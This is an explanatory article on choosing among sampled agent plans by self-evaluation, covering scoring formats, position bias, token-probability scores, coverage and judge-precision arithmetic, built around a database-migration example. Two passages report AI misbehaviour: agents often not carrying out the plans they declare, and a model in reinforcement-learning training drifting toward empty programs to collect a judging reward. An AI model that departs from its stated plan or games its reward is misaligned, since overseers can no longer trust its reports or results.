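# Best-of-N selection of agent plans by self-evaluation

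## Sampling several plans and letting the model choose

Best-of-N selection by self-evaluation is a way to improve an AI agent's work without retraining it. The agent writes N candidate plans for a task, the same model judges which is best, and the agent carries out that plan. The method helps only if the model sometimes writes a good plan and can tell it apart from the bad ones.

### Agents and their plans

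Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An agent is a language model connected to something it can operate, such as a computer terminal. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The text starts with standing instructions and the task. The model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the command and its output are added to the text the model uses to write the next command. The loop stops when the agent submits its work or runs out of time or room for text.

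An agent moving a web service to a new database might run a command that copies one table. That command is an action, as is a code edit or a plain reply, under the definition in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026). A trajectory is the record of the whole attempt, including everything the computer returned. A plan is a course of steps proposed beforehand, and its level of detail varies. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024), a plan is a loose set of observations and sketches that help with a problem, while in *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) it is an exact sequence of tool calls with the parameters filled in.

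Agents do not always follow their plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents declare a plan, passed it to a general-purpose executor, and used fixed rules to check whether the declared steps happened in order. On three of four benchmarks (simulated household tasks, web browsing and software repair), only 12% to 45% of runs kept to the plan, depending on the model. The abstract's range of 22–45% leaves out the weakest pairing. On the household tasks, runs almost never kept to plans of eight steps or more. These percentages are imprecise because the rules agreed only modestly with human annotators, who agreed no better with each other. Still, even when a judge picks the best plan, the agent may not carry it out.

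### Why one task gives different plans

The variety comes from the random draw of tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token i the score z_i, then at temperature T the chance of drawing it is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, and the model writes essentially the same plan every time. At T = 1, the software samples from the model's unchanged probabilities.

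Suppose each plan for the database move opens with a single token, and at T = 1 that token has a 60% chance of starting a backup, a 30% chance of starting new tables and a 10% chance of starting a shutdown of the service. Four sampled plans will then all open the same way about 14% of the time. At T = 0.5 the chances become 78%, 20% and 2%, and all four agree about 38% of the time. The opening also affects the rest of the plan, since the model computes each token from the ones before it.

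Sampled plans can be worded differently and still share the same idea. Wang and colleagues sampled programs at a temperature of 0.9 and found that repeated samples often changed minor details but kept the same underlying mistake. If every candidate plan has the same flaw, the model can't avoid it by choosing among them.

### The procedure

For whole plans, best-of-N selection has four steps:

1. Sample: give the model the task N times at a temperature above zero and collect the plans p_1, …, p_N.
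2. Judge: show the model the task x and the plans, and have it produce a score S(x, p_i) for each, or a comparison between them.
3. Choose: keep the plan with the highest score, breaking ties at random.
4. Execute: carry out that plan and discard the others.

In self-evaluation, the same model samples the plans (step 1) and judges them (step 2), and only the prompt differs. The model can judge in several ways, such as scoring each plan separately or picking one from a list.

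The procedure also works on single actions and on whole trajectories. With actions, the agent goes through all four steps at every turn, sampling N possible next commands, running one and reading the output before it samples again. With trajectories, execution comes first. The agent makes N complete attempts, and the judge then picks one. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this with web-browsing agents and used the agent's own model as the judge. Their prompt listed criteria such as progress toward the goal, efficiency, pointless repetition and the severity of errors, and it required the number of the best attempt and an explanation.

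A judge of trajectories has far more information, since it can read what happened. But N attempts need N separate copies of the environment, and Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on a user's own machine has only one. For example, the owner of a live database will not let an agent migrate it four times to compare the results.

### Four plans for one database

Suppose the agent samples these four plans for the migration.

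| Plan | Steps, in order |
|---|---|
| A | Stop the service; back up the old database; copy the data; compare row counts; point the service at the new database; restart |
| B | Back up the old database; make the service read-only; copy the data; switch over; run the service's tests; allow writing again |
| C | Make the service read-only; copy the data; switch over; allow writing again; delete the old database |
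| D | Back up the old database; have the service write to both databases; copy the older records; compare the two; switch over |

Plan C is the shortest and omits the backup. It can work, but if the copying silently drops some records, the deletion makes the loss permanent. The owner wants a migration that can be undone, so plan C counts as incorrect here even when nothing goes wrong, and the other three plans count as correct.

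Before execution, the judge has only the text of the task, the four plans, and whatever the agent has already learned about the system. A judge that checks for a backup can find from this text that one is missing. But Plan A could fail for reasons the text doesn't show. The disk may be too full for a backup, the new database may reject the old date format, or a row count that doesn't exist until the plan runs may not match. The judge would have to predict these failures from general knowledge of databases.

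### Average success, coverage and the oracle

An agent's success without selection is its pass@1, the average share of tasks it solves in a single attempt. Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of tasks for which at least one of N candidates is correct. If each candidate for a task is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one correct candidate is

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

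Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different coverage. Suppose one agent solves each of two tasks half the time, while another always solves the first task and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four candidates, the first agent's coverage rises to about 94%, while the second agent's stays at 50%. Extra samples raise coverage only on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

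An oracle is a hypothetical judge that always picks a correct candidate if there is one. Its success rate equals coverage, so no real judge can do better than coverage. Among the four migration plans, a random pick is correct 75% of the time and an oracle is always correct. A judge that favors short plans always picks C, which is wrong, so selection can do worse than picking at random.

Perfect selection among several attempts would often solve many more tasks than a single attempt does. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct to generate repeated solutions to SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample, and at least one of 250 samples was correct for 56%. Kwok and colleagues report that perfect selection would score 98.9% on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of terminal tasks.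 However, they pooled trajectories from the benchmark's whole public leaderboard, so that figure is not the maximum for any one agent choosing among its own attempts.

Papers sometimes use "best-of-n" loosely. Wang and colleagues apply it to a pass@200 score, which should be classed as coverage because no judge made a selection.

### Why let the model judge its own plans

For code, running each candidate against tests is often a better way to judge it than asking any model. A plan for a live system usually can't be tested before somebody carries it out. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) points out that practical applications in general rarely supply such outside feedback, because nobody knows the solution to a new problem in advance and writing thorough tests takes a lot of work.

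Another model could judge the plans, but training one to do so takes labelled examples. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, labelled 100 sampled solutions for each of about 7,500 training problems, some 750,000 in all. This was feasible because school mathematics, unlike a database migration, comes with an answer key. An existing second model needs no training, but someone has to pay for it or host it, and if it is much stronger than the planner, it could do the task itself. The selectors that Bhandari and colleagues used could each solve over 80% of the benchmark's tasks alone, compared with about 47% and 73% for the two agents they guided. Self-evaluation uses extra tokens, but it needs nothing beyond the model already in use.

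The remaining reason is that people expect checking an answer to be easier than producing one. Cobbe and colleagues wrote of "verification being a simpler task than generation in general". This is plainly right in some domains. Finding a way to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 takes some search, while checking that (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24 takes a moment. Chen and colleagues call the belief common and cite work that casts doubt on it, including findings that models sometimes reject their own correct plans. In their tests, CodeLlama-13B, a small and now old model, judged database queries it had written. Given one correct and one wrong query, it scored the correct one higher 58% of the time on one dataset and 49% on another, where chance would give 50%.

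Checking a plan is probably easier than writing one for some flaws but not for others. A model can notice that plan C has no backup just by reading the plan. To foresee that the new database will reject the old dates, it needs the same knowledge that the planner needed and may not have had.

### From answer verifiers to plans

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues applied best-of-N selection to school mathematics, using a separately trained model to choose among finished solutions rather than having a model choose among its own plans. They fine-tuned one model to write solutions and another, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions at a temperature of 0.7 and kept the one the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small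 solver with a large verifier, and the researchers suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the trained judge with GPT-4 rating its own work. One task was to write four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. GPT-4 sampled five short writing plans, voted five times on which was most promising, wrote five passages from the winning plan, and voted again to choose a passage. In a blind comparison, human readers preferred the result to a passage written from a single plan in 41 of 100 cases, preferred the single-plan passage in 21, and found the two about equal in the rest. Because GPT-4 chose among both plans and passages, the experiment does not show how much the choice of plan contributed.

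Their best-known result concerns the Game of 24, the number puzzle above. GPT-4 proposed one arithmetic step at a time, rated each partial solution "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and kept the best five at each step. It solved 74% of 100 hard puzzles, compared with 4% when it reasoned straight through to an answer. Choosing better among finished answers cannot explain this gap, because an oracle picking from 100 straight-through attempts would have solved only 49%. About 60% of the straight-through attempts had already gone wrong at the first step, and rating partial solutions let the search abandon such starts.

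The same self-ratings could also mislead the search. In crossword puzzles, GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct word as impossible because it did not recognize it, and the search then backtracked from a correct partial solution. For example, it classified "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda". The method solved 4 of 20 crosswords, and would have solved 7 if it had output the best grid it reached in each.

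Wang and colleagues moved the search to plans in ordinary language with a method called PlanSearch. The model lists a few observations about a programming problem, combines them in small subsets, derives further observations from each subset, and turns each resulting set into a plan and then into code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% of recent competition problems in a single attempt. It produced at least one correct program for 55.6% of the problems with 200 plain samples, and for 77.0% with 200 PlanSearch samples. Tests, not the model, determined which programs were correct, so these figures don't measure the model's ability to pick out good candidates.

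PlanSearch is relevant to plan selection mainly because of a smaller experiment in the paper. Wang and colleagues took 75 problems of medium difficulty, had GPT-4o-mini write five solution sketches for each, and sampled 25 programs from every sketch. For most sketches, either nearly all the programs were correct or nearly none were. On such problems, the plan largely determines whether the code will be correct, so a judge that could pick the right sketch would achieve most of the possible improvement. Choosing well matters more when an agent samples more varied plans, because variety can make a single attempt less likely to succeed, as PlanSearch did for several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

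Agents now use selection to choose among single actions, whole plans and executed trajectories. *Mid-Harness* (2026) adds a selection step between a terminal agent's model and the software that runs its commands, so the agent compares N candidate actions before executing one. In *MCP-Cosmos*, agents try out tool calls in a simulation, and then a language model or a fixed rule picks the plan to run for real. The "search" mode of Oota and colleagues executes several plans, and a judge then picks among the resulting trajectories.

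## Ways a model can judge its own candidates

A model can judge its candidates by writing a score for each one or by stating which it prefers. An agent can also rank candidates without asking the model to evaluate them, either by using the probabilities the model computed while writing them or by counting how often the same answer comes up. These methods differ in how much compute they use and in the kinds of mistakes they make.

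### Scores, lists and pairs

Written judgement comes in three formats. In pointwise judging, the model reads the task and one candidate and writes a score, such as 7 out of 10. It scores each candidate separately, and the agent keeps the one with the highest score. In listwise judging, the model reads the task and all N candidates in one prompt and writes the number of the best. In pairwise judging, it reads the task and two candidates and writes which is better, often with a score for each. Software then combines many comparisons into a ranking, for example by counting wins.

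| Format | Input to each call | Output of each call | Calls for N candidates | Calls for N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise | Task and all N candidates | One choice | 1 | 1 |
| Pointwise | Task and one candidate | One score | N | 8 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | Task and two candidates | A preference, often with two scores | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 |

Listwise judging takes the least compute, but as *Mid-Harness* points out, the model has to distinguish and rank all the candidates in a single response. This can get harder as the list grows. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested a listwise prompt that asks for the response most consistent with the others. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 87.3% with 8 candidates to 85.7% with 64.

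Pointwise judging avoids the long prompt, but the model must apply the same standard across separate calls. It often gives nearly every candidate a high score. In one programming problem examined in *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge gave 12 of 16 programs 10 out of 10, and the one it selected was too slow to pass. Only four of the 16 were correct. Pairwise judging found one of them because reading two programs side by side showed the difference between their algorithms. Similarly, a judge reading migration plan C alone might find it short and sensible, but would probably notice the missing backup when reading it next to plan B.

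Singh and colleagues also compared the formats on SWE-bench Lite, this time using self-evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 software issues, then judged them from the issue and the patches alone, without test results or access to the rest of the code. Submitting the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, pointwise selection resolved 28.3%, and pairwise selection resolved 33.3%, which is 15 more issues than pointwise. Pairwise judging also did best in *Mid-Harness* when a terminal agent judged its own actions.

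Pairwise judging still led by about 45% to 33% on coding problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct when each method had 64 model calls in total, including the calls that wrote the candidates. Without that limit, a pairwise judge makes more calls, so extra computation could explain part of its advantage.

### Comparing fewer pairs

With 16 candidates there are 120 pairs, but Singh and colleagues used at most 48 comparisons. Their method first gives every candidate a minimum number of comparisons. It then pairs candidates with similar results so far, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because comparing a strong candidate with a weak one adds little information.

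The method also gives more weight to clear wins. In each comparison, the model rates both candidates from 1 to 10. If the ratings are r_i and r_j, the comparison has the weight

w_ij = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, τ),

where τ is a small minimum that keeps near-ties from counting for nothing. The candidate's overall score is its weighted win rate,

μ_i = Σ_j w_ij v_ij / Σ_j w_ij,

where v_ij is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A candidate that wins 9 to 3 and loses 5 to 6 has an ordinary win rate of 50%, but its weighted win rate is 86%.

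Comparing candidates in pairs helped more than choosing the pairs carefully. On 131 recent programming problems, the tournament scored 76.3% and random pairing 72.5%, a difference of five problems.

### Position bias

A pairwise verdict can depend on which candidate comes first in the prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three small models judge 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts disagreed for 25% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 76% with Llama3-8B-Instruct.

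Some of that disagreement may be random, since a judge can give different verdicts even when the order stays the same. Position bias is a consistent preference for one slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) separates the two in a test on text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs, choosing whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 142 pairs, and its verdicts leaned much less to one side.

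According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. This is a problem for self-evaluation because plans sampled from one model for the same task are often close.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. The Bradley–Terry model shows why this works. It gives each candidate a strength q and computes the chance that one beats the other from the difference in strength. *DIAL* (2026) describes versions of the model with an added term for display order. If b is the advantage of coming first, the log-odds that plan A beats plan B (the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's) are

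q_A − q_B + b when A comes first, and

q_A − q_B − b when A comes second.

Averaging the log-odds over both orders gives q_A − q_B, so the bias cancels. Suppose A is stronger by 0.5 and the judge favours the second slot, with b = −1. A then wins 38% of the time when it comes first and 82% when it comes second. The two log-odds average to 0.5, a 62% chance that A wins.

This works less well if the judge only names a winner. In the example, the judge will probably pick the second slot both times, so each plan wins once and they tie. Swapping keeps the bias from deciding the winner, but it doesn't show which plan is better. It also doubles the number of calls, from 28 to 56 for eight candidates.

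Pointwise judging can have a similar problem if the prompt lists a description for each possible score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, reordered five such descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On one dataset, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias. Across the experiments, reordering the list changed the top candidate for 15% to 41% of prompts.

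### Scoring with the judge's probabilities

A judge that writes whole-number scores often gives two candidates the same score. Kwok and colleagues found ties in 27% of comparisons between terminal-agent trajectories. Their method, LLM-as-a-Verifier, reduces ties by using the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible scores.

The judge reads the task, two trajectories and one criterion, and scores each trajectory on a scale with 20 levels. The levels are letters so that software can more easily read the probability of each. Suppose that on a simpler five-point scale, the judge gives one trajectory a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the other a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. An ordinary judge that writes its most probable score would give both trajectories a 4, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 4.1.

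The method averages this expected score over several criteria and several repeats:

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g).

Here x is the task, τ is the trajectory, C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repeats, v_g is one of the G score levels, and φ(v_g) is its numerical value. The three criteria for coding agents are whether the trajectory meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs contain no signs of failure.

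The method then rescales R to run from 0 to 1 and converts the difference between two trajectories into a preference:

P(τ_i beats τ_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x, τ_i) − R(x, τ_j)))).

The two R values can differ by at most 1, so this preference always lies between 27% and 73%, and no single comparison can count as a complete win.

A pivot tournament decides which trajectories to compare:

1. Arrange the N candidates in a random ring and compare each with its neighbours, which takes N comparisons. Every candidate appears once in the first slot and once in the second, so position bias cancels on average without any extra calls.
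2. Take the k candidates with the best average preference as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with each other.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average preference over all its comparisons.

With N candidates and k pivots, the algorithm makes at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. For eight candidates and two pivots, that gives 8 + 12 + 1 = 21, but the algorithm makes only 17 or 18 because it skips pairs it has already compared in the ring. Comparing all pairs would take 28. With the usual settings of three criteria and eight repeats, each comparison takes 24 calls.

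Comparing only some of the pairs lowers accuracy only slightly. In a test with 20 trajectories per task, judging every pair took 13,111 comparisons and selected a successful trajectory 67.4% of the time. Using three pivots took 4,723 comparisons and reached 66.2%. A single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time.

### What finer scoring gains

Kwok and colleagues measured how often the judge scored a successful trajectory above a failed one for the same task. This pairwise accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as they increased the score's granularity from 1 to 20. In a separate test, judging by a single criterion gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and using all three criteria together gave 78.3%.

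One example, a task to speed up a database query without changing its output, helps explain where the gain comes from. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and checked that the outputs matched. The other checked its query against an altered copy of the database, and its query failed the hidden test. Over 100 evaluations, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct trajectory 12 times and tied 88 times. With expected scores on the same scale, the judge preferred the correct one 69 times and the wrong one 31 times, and a 20-level scale raised the correct count to 77. Tossing a coin for the 88 ties would already give about 56 correct choices, so expected scores on the 20-level scale added roughly 21.

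Outside users can't read the token probabilities of some leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both trajectories and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. With one evaluation per pair, this method was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for the whole-number scores that GPT-5.5 wrote itself.

The effect on finished tasks was smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked software issues, the judge chose among three candidates per issue, one each from MiniMax M2.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. The candidates' average success rate was 76.1%. The selected trajectories reached 78.2%, about a quarter of the possible improvement, since an oracle would have reached 84.4%. They beat Claude Opus 4.5 alone, the best of the three models at 76.8%, by 1.4 points. On Terminal-Bench V2, choosing among five GPT-5.5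 trajectories raised success from 83.1% to 86.5%, with an oracle at 92.1%.

In all of these benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged candidates it had not written, so the results don't measure self-evaluation. An agent can use the same scoring method on its own work, but it may not get the same accuracy.

### Majority voting and token probabilities

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no judging calls. The model solves the problem several times, and software picks the most common final answer. This suits mathematics, where different solutions can end in the same number, but it suits agents much less well, because two commands that do the same thing can be worded differently and so be counted as different answers.

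In *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) give the example of "ls -ltr" and "ls -trl", which list files identically but count as different answers in an exact-match vote. When they sampled five Bash commands for each request, the vote had no single winner 86% of the time. Whole plans are longer than commands, so exact matches between them should be even rarer.

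Their alternative, Soft Self-Consistency, scores each command by the probabilities the model gave its tokens:

score(y) = f(p(y_1 | x), p(y_2 | x, y_1), …, p(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})).

The function f is the minimum, the mean or the product, whichever works best on a separate set of tasks. A single improbable token gives a command a low score under the minimum, but the other tokens can offset it under the mean.

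The researchers tested this with CodeLlama-34B, now an old model, and ten samples per decision.

| Task | Single most probable attempt | Majority voting | Soft Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash commands | 27.1% | 28.7% | 30.0% |
| Online shopping | 16.0% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
| Household tasks in a text game | 18.7% | 20.5% | 25.2% |

The Bash difference is within the variation between runs, and the shopping test had only 50 requests. The household result, on 134 tasks, is somewhat stronger evidence. On Bash, choosing by the confidence the model stated in words scored 27.6%, slightly worse than majority voting.

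Kang and colleagues use more of the model's output. Their measure, self-certainty, considers the probabilities of all possible tokens at each step, including those the software didn't draw:

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σ_i Σ_j log(V · p(j | x, y_<i)).

Here n is the length of the response, V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and p(j | x, y_<i) is the probability of token j at step i. The result is zero if every token is equally likely, and it rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. With a four-token vocabulary, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. The model already computes these probabilities while writing the response, so the measure takes almost no extra computation.

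Kang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) compared five such measures on recent mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only self-certainty kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 64. The other four levelled off or declined after 16 candidates and tended to favour longer responses. Responses that never reached an answer, such as those that repeated themselves, even scored well on perplexity, a standard measure based on the probabilities of the drawn tokens.

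Where voting is possible, though, it works better. In the preprint, Kang and colleagues report average accuracy over four benchmarks of mathematics and code reasoning. Taking the first usable answer gave 47.9%, self-certainty 52.7% and majority voting 56.2%. They then combined the two by ranking the responses by self-certainty and giving the response in place r

v(r) = (N − r + 1)^p

votes for its answer, where the setting p controls how much the ranking matters. In their example, six responses to a question about the price of glasses gave three different answers. The most certain response was wrong, and so was the most common answer, which came from the three least certain responses. The correct answer came second and third in the ranking. With p = 1, it received 5 + 4 = 9 votes and the wrong answers 6 each. Over the four benchmarks, however, this combination averaged only about 56.5%, barely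 better than a plain vote.

Self-certainty is more useful where voting can't work. Choosing programs by self-certainty beat taking the single most probable attempt with both models the researchers tried. It is less clear whether self-certainty helps with plans. High probabilities can mean that a plan is likely to work, or just that it resembles many plans in the training data. A migration plan without a backup may resemble that data as closely as one with a backup.

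### Training one model to write and compare

The methods so far use a model without further training. Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to both write and judge candidates, using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The training problems came from a set of 24,000 coding problems. For each one, the model wrote four programs and judged pairs of them. Tests determined which programs were correct, and the rewards for both writing and judging were based on the results.

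A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. For a comparison of programs A and B, the reward was

r = ½ Σ_{i∈{A,B}} 1[|v_i − y_i| ≤ 0.2] · (1 − |v_i − y_i|),

where v_i is the model's score for program i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the score is within 0.2 of the truth and as 0 if it isn't. Scoring a correct program at 0.9 therefore earns 0.45 for that half of the comparison, while scoring it at 0.5 earns nothing.

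The researchers added this threshold because, without it, the model learned to score everything near the middle, which was safe but useless for choosing. Another failure arose because the same model both wrote and judged the programs. If training included pairs in which both programs were incorrect, the model could drift towards writing empty programs, which were easy to judge correctly and so earned the judging reward. The researchers therefore trained only on pairs with at least one correct program.

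Training a model to compare pairs of programs worked better than training it to score them one at a time. On 279 programming problems with 16 candidates each, the model trained on pairs selected a correct program 53.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a version that learned to score programs individually and selected by those scores. Learning to compare programs also made the model better at writing them. Its single attempts succeeded 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more often than those of a model trained only on writing programs. All of these gains depended on having tests that could label programs as correct or incorrect.

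### What repeated judging can correct

A model can improve any written judgement by making it several times and averaging the scores. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality, plus a bias that is the same every time, plus an independent random error with variance σ². Averaging K scores reduces the variance of the random error to σ²/K but doesn't change the bias.

Kwok and colleagues found gains that fit this pattern. Going from one evaluation to 16 raised pairwise accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, with most of the improvement coming early. They attribute the levelling off to errors that recur across evaluations on harder examples. With ordinary whole-number scoring, averaging repeated evaluations also cut the rate of ties from 27% to 5.5%.

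When the bias favours the wrong candidate, repeated scoring makes the wrong choice more likely. Suppose a judge overlooks the missing backup and gives plan C an average of 16 out of 20, while plan A averages 15. If the random error in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the judge picks plan C about 59% of the time after one round of scoring and about 83% of the time after averaging 16 rounds.

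Some biases average out if the prompt changes between repeats. Xu and colleagues compared ten evaluations that kept the score descriptions in the same order with ten that varied the order. Scores from the varied orders agreed measurably better with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, and never measurably worse. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten.

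Reordering the plans can't correct errors unrelated to their order. If a model lacks information about the new database's date format, it will miss a problem with that format in every repeat, whichever plan comes first.

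## How much selection can gain

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on search agents, writes the success rate of selection as a product of two factors:

selected accuracy = coverage × chance of picking a correct candidate when there is one.

The second factor, the chance of picking a correct candidate when the pool contains one, is partly luck. If four candidates are each independently correct half the time, coverage is 94% and a random pick is correct 50% of the time. When the pool contains a correct candidate, a random pick is therefore correct 53% of the time (50/94), and a judge is useful only if it does better than that.

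### Coverage is the easier half

More samples can raise coverage a lot while barely raising selected accuracy. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, now an old model, attempt 128 problems from MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. They also chose answers by majority vote, by a separately trained scoring model, and by a vote weighted with that model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy.

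Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to easier school problems and found that over 90% used valid reasoning, even on problems the model seldom solved. A judge could therefore usually find valid reasoning in the rare correct solutions.

Coverage also depends on how evenly success is spread across tasks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the MATH samples and found that the model's average success rate per problem was 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. They actually covered 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

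Some tasks stay unsolved however many attempts are made. Iyengar counted 26 issues, of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that none of 175 submitted agent systems had resolved. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) calls a task recoverable if a reference attempt, such as the first sample, is wrong but another candidate is correct. Selection can improve on the reference attempt only on recoverable tasks, so even a perfect judge adds little when there are few of them.

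### A judge that accepts or rejects

The simplest judge reads one candidate at a time and either accepts or rejects it. Its true positive rate, t, is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and its false positive rate, f, is the share of incorrect ones it accepts.

Suppose an agent's plans for a difficult database migration are correct half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct plans and 60% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 plans, the results would be:

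| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Incorrect plans | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| All plans | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Of the 75 accepted plans, 45 are correct, or 60%. In general, if a plan is correct with probability p, the judge accepts a share

q = pt + (1 − p)f

of all plans, and the share of accepted plans that are correct, known as precision, is

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

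Equivalently, acceptance multiplies the odds that a plan is correct by t/f. Here t/f is 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2.

For this judge, accepting incorrect plans lowers precision much more than rejecting correct ones. Reducing the share of incorrect plans it accepts, f, from 60% to 20% raises precision from 60% to 82%, while increasing the share of correct plans it accepts, t, from 90% to 100% raises precision only to 62.5%. When the judge rejects a correct plan, the agent can still choose another one, but an incorrect plan that the judge accepts is as likely to be chosen as any correct plan it accepts.

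The gain also depends on how often the planner produces correct plans, and it is small when nearly all plans are bad or nearly all are good. With t/f at 1.5, acceptance raises the chance that a plan is correct from 10% to 14%, from 50% to 60%, or from 90% to 93%.

Language models can have a false positive rate close to 60% when they judge answers. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to 500 MATH problems. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. At those rates, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would have a 65% chance after a judge accepted it.

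### How many candidates it takes

Now suppose the agent writes N plans, the judge rules on each, and the agent picks at random among the accepted ones. If the judge rejects them all, the agent picks at random among the rejected ones. The judge rejects all N with probability (1 − q)^N, and a rejected plan is correct with probability p(1 − t)/(1 − q), which is 5 out of 25 in the table. The chance of success is therefore

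success = (1 − (1 − q)^N) · pt/q + (1 − q)^N · p(1 − t)/(1 − q).

With four plans, the judge accepts at least one of them 99.6% of the time. The chance of success is 0.996 × 0.60 + 0.004 × 0.20, or about 59.8%. The next table compares this judge with a stricter one that has the same t.

| Number of plans | Coverage | Success with f = 60% | Success with f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
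| 2 | 75% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 59.8% | 78.9% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 60% | 81.8% |

Rearranging the formula shows how quickly the gain arrives:

success = p + (precision − p) · (1 − (1 − q)^(N−1)).

Selection can add at most precision − p, and the second plan provides a fraction q of that gain. With a lenient judge, the maximum gain is small and a few plans provide nearly all of it. When q is 75%, two plans provide 75% of the possible gain and four provide 98%.

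More samples stop helping because this judge can't rank the plans it accepts. Any accepted plan is as likely to be wrong as any other, so the agent could write plans one at a time and stop at the first acceptance, with the same expected result. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same precision formula for a single question and shows that stopping at the first acceptance takes 1/q samples on average, or 1.3 plans for the lenient judge. In Iyengar's simulations on competitive programming problems, this method matched the success of a fixed number of samples while spending 5% to 25% less.

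The success rate depends on what the agent does when the judge accepts nothing. Iyengar counts that case as a failure, which removes the second half of the success formula. This can lower the success rate considerably when there are few candidates. One software agent resolved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified issues with a single attempt, but only 25.1% if it withheld patches that the judge rejected, because the judge had rejected nearly a quarter of the correct ones. Submitting a rejected patch carries no penalty on a benchmark, but the owner of a live database might prefer no migration to one that the judge has rejected.

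### Judges that add nothing or do harm

If f equals t, the judge accepts correct and incorrect plans at the same rate, so its verdict carries no information. Precision and success then both equal p, however many plans the agent writes.

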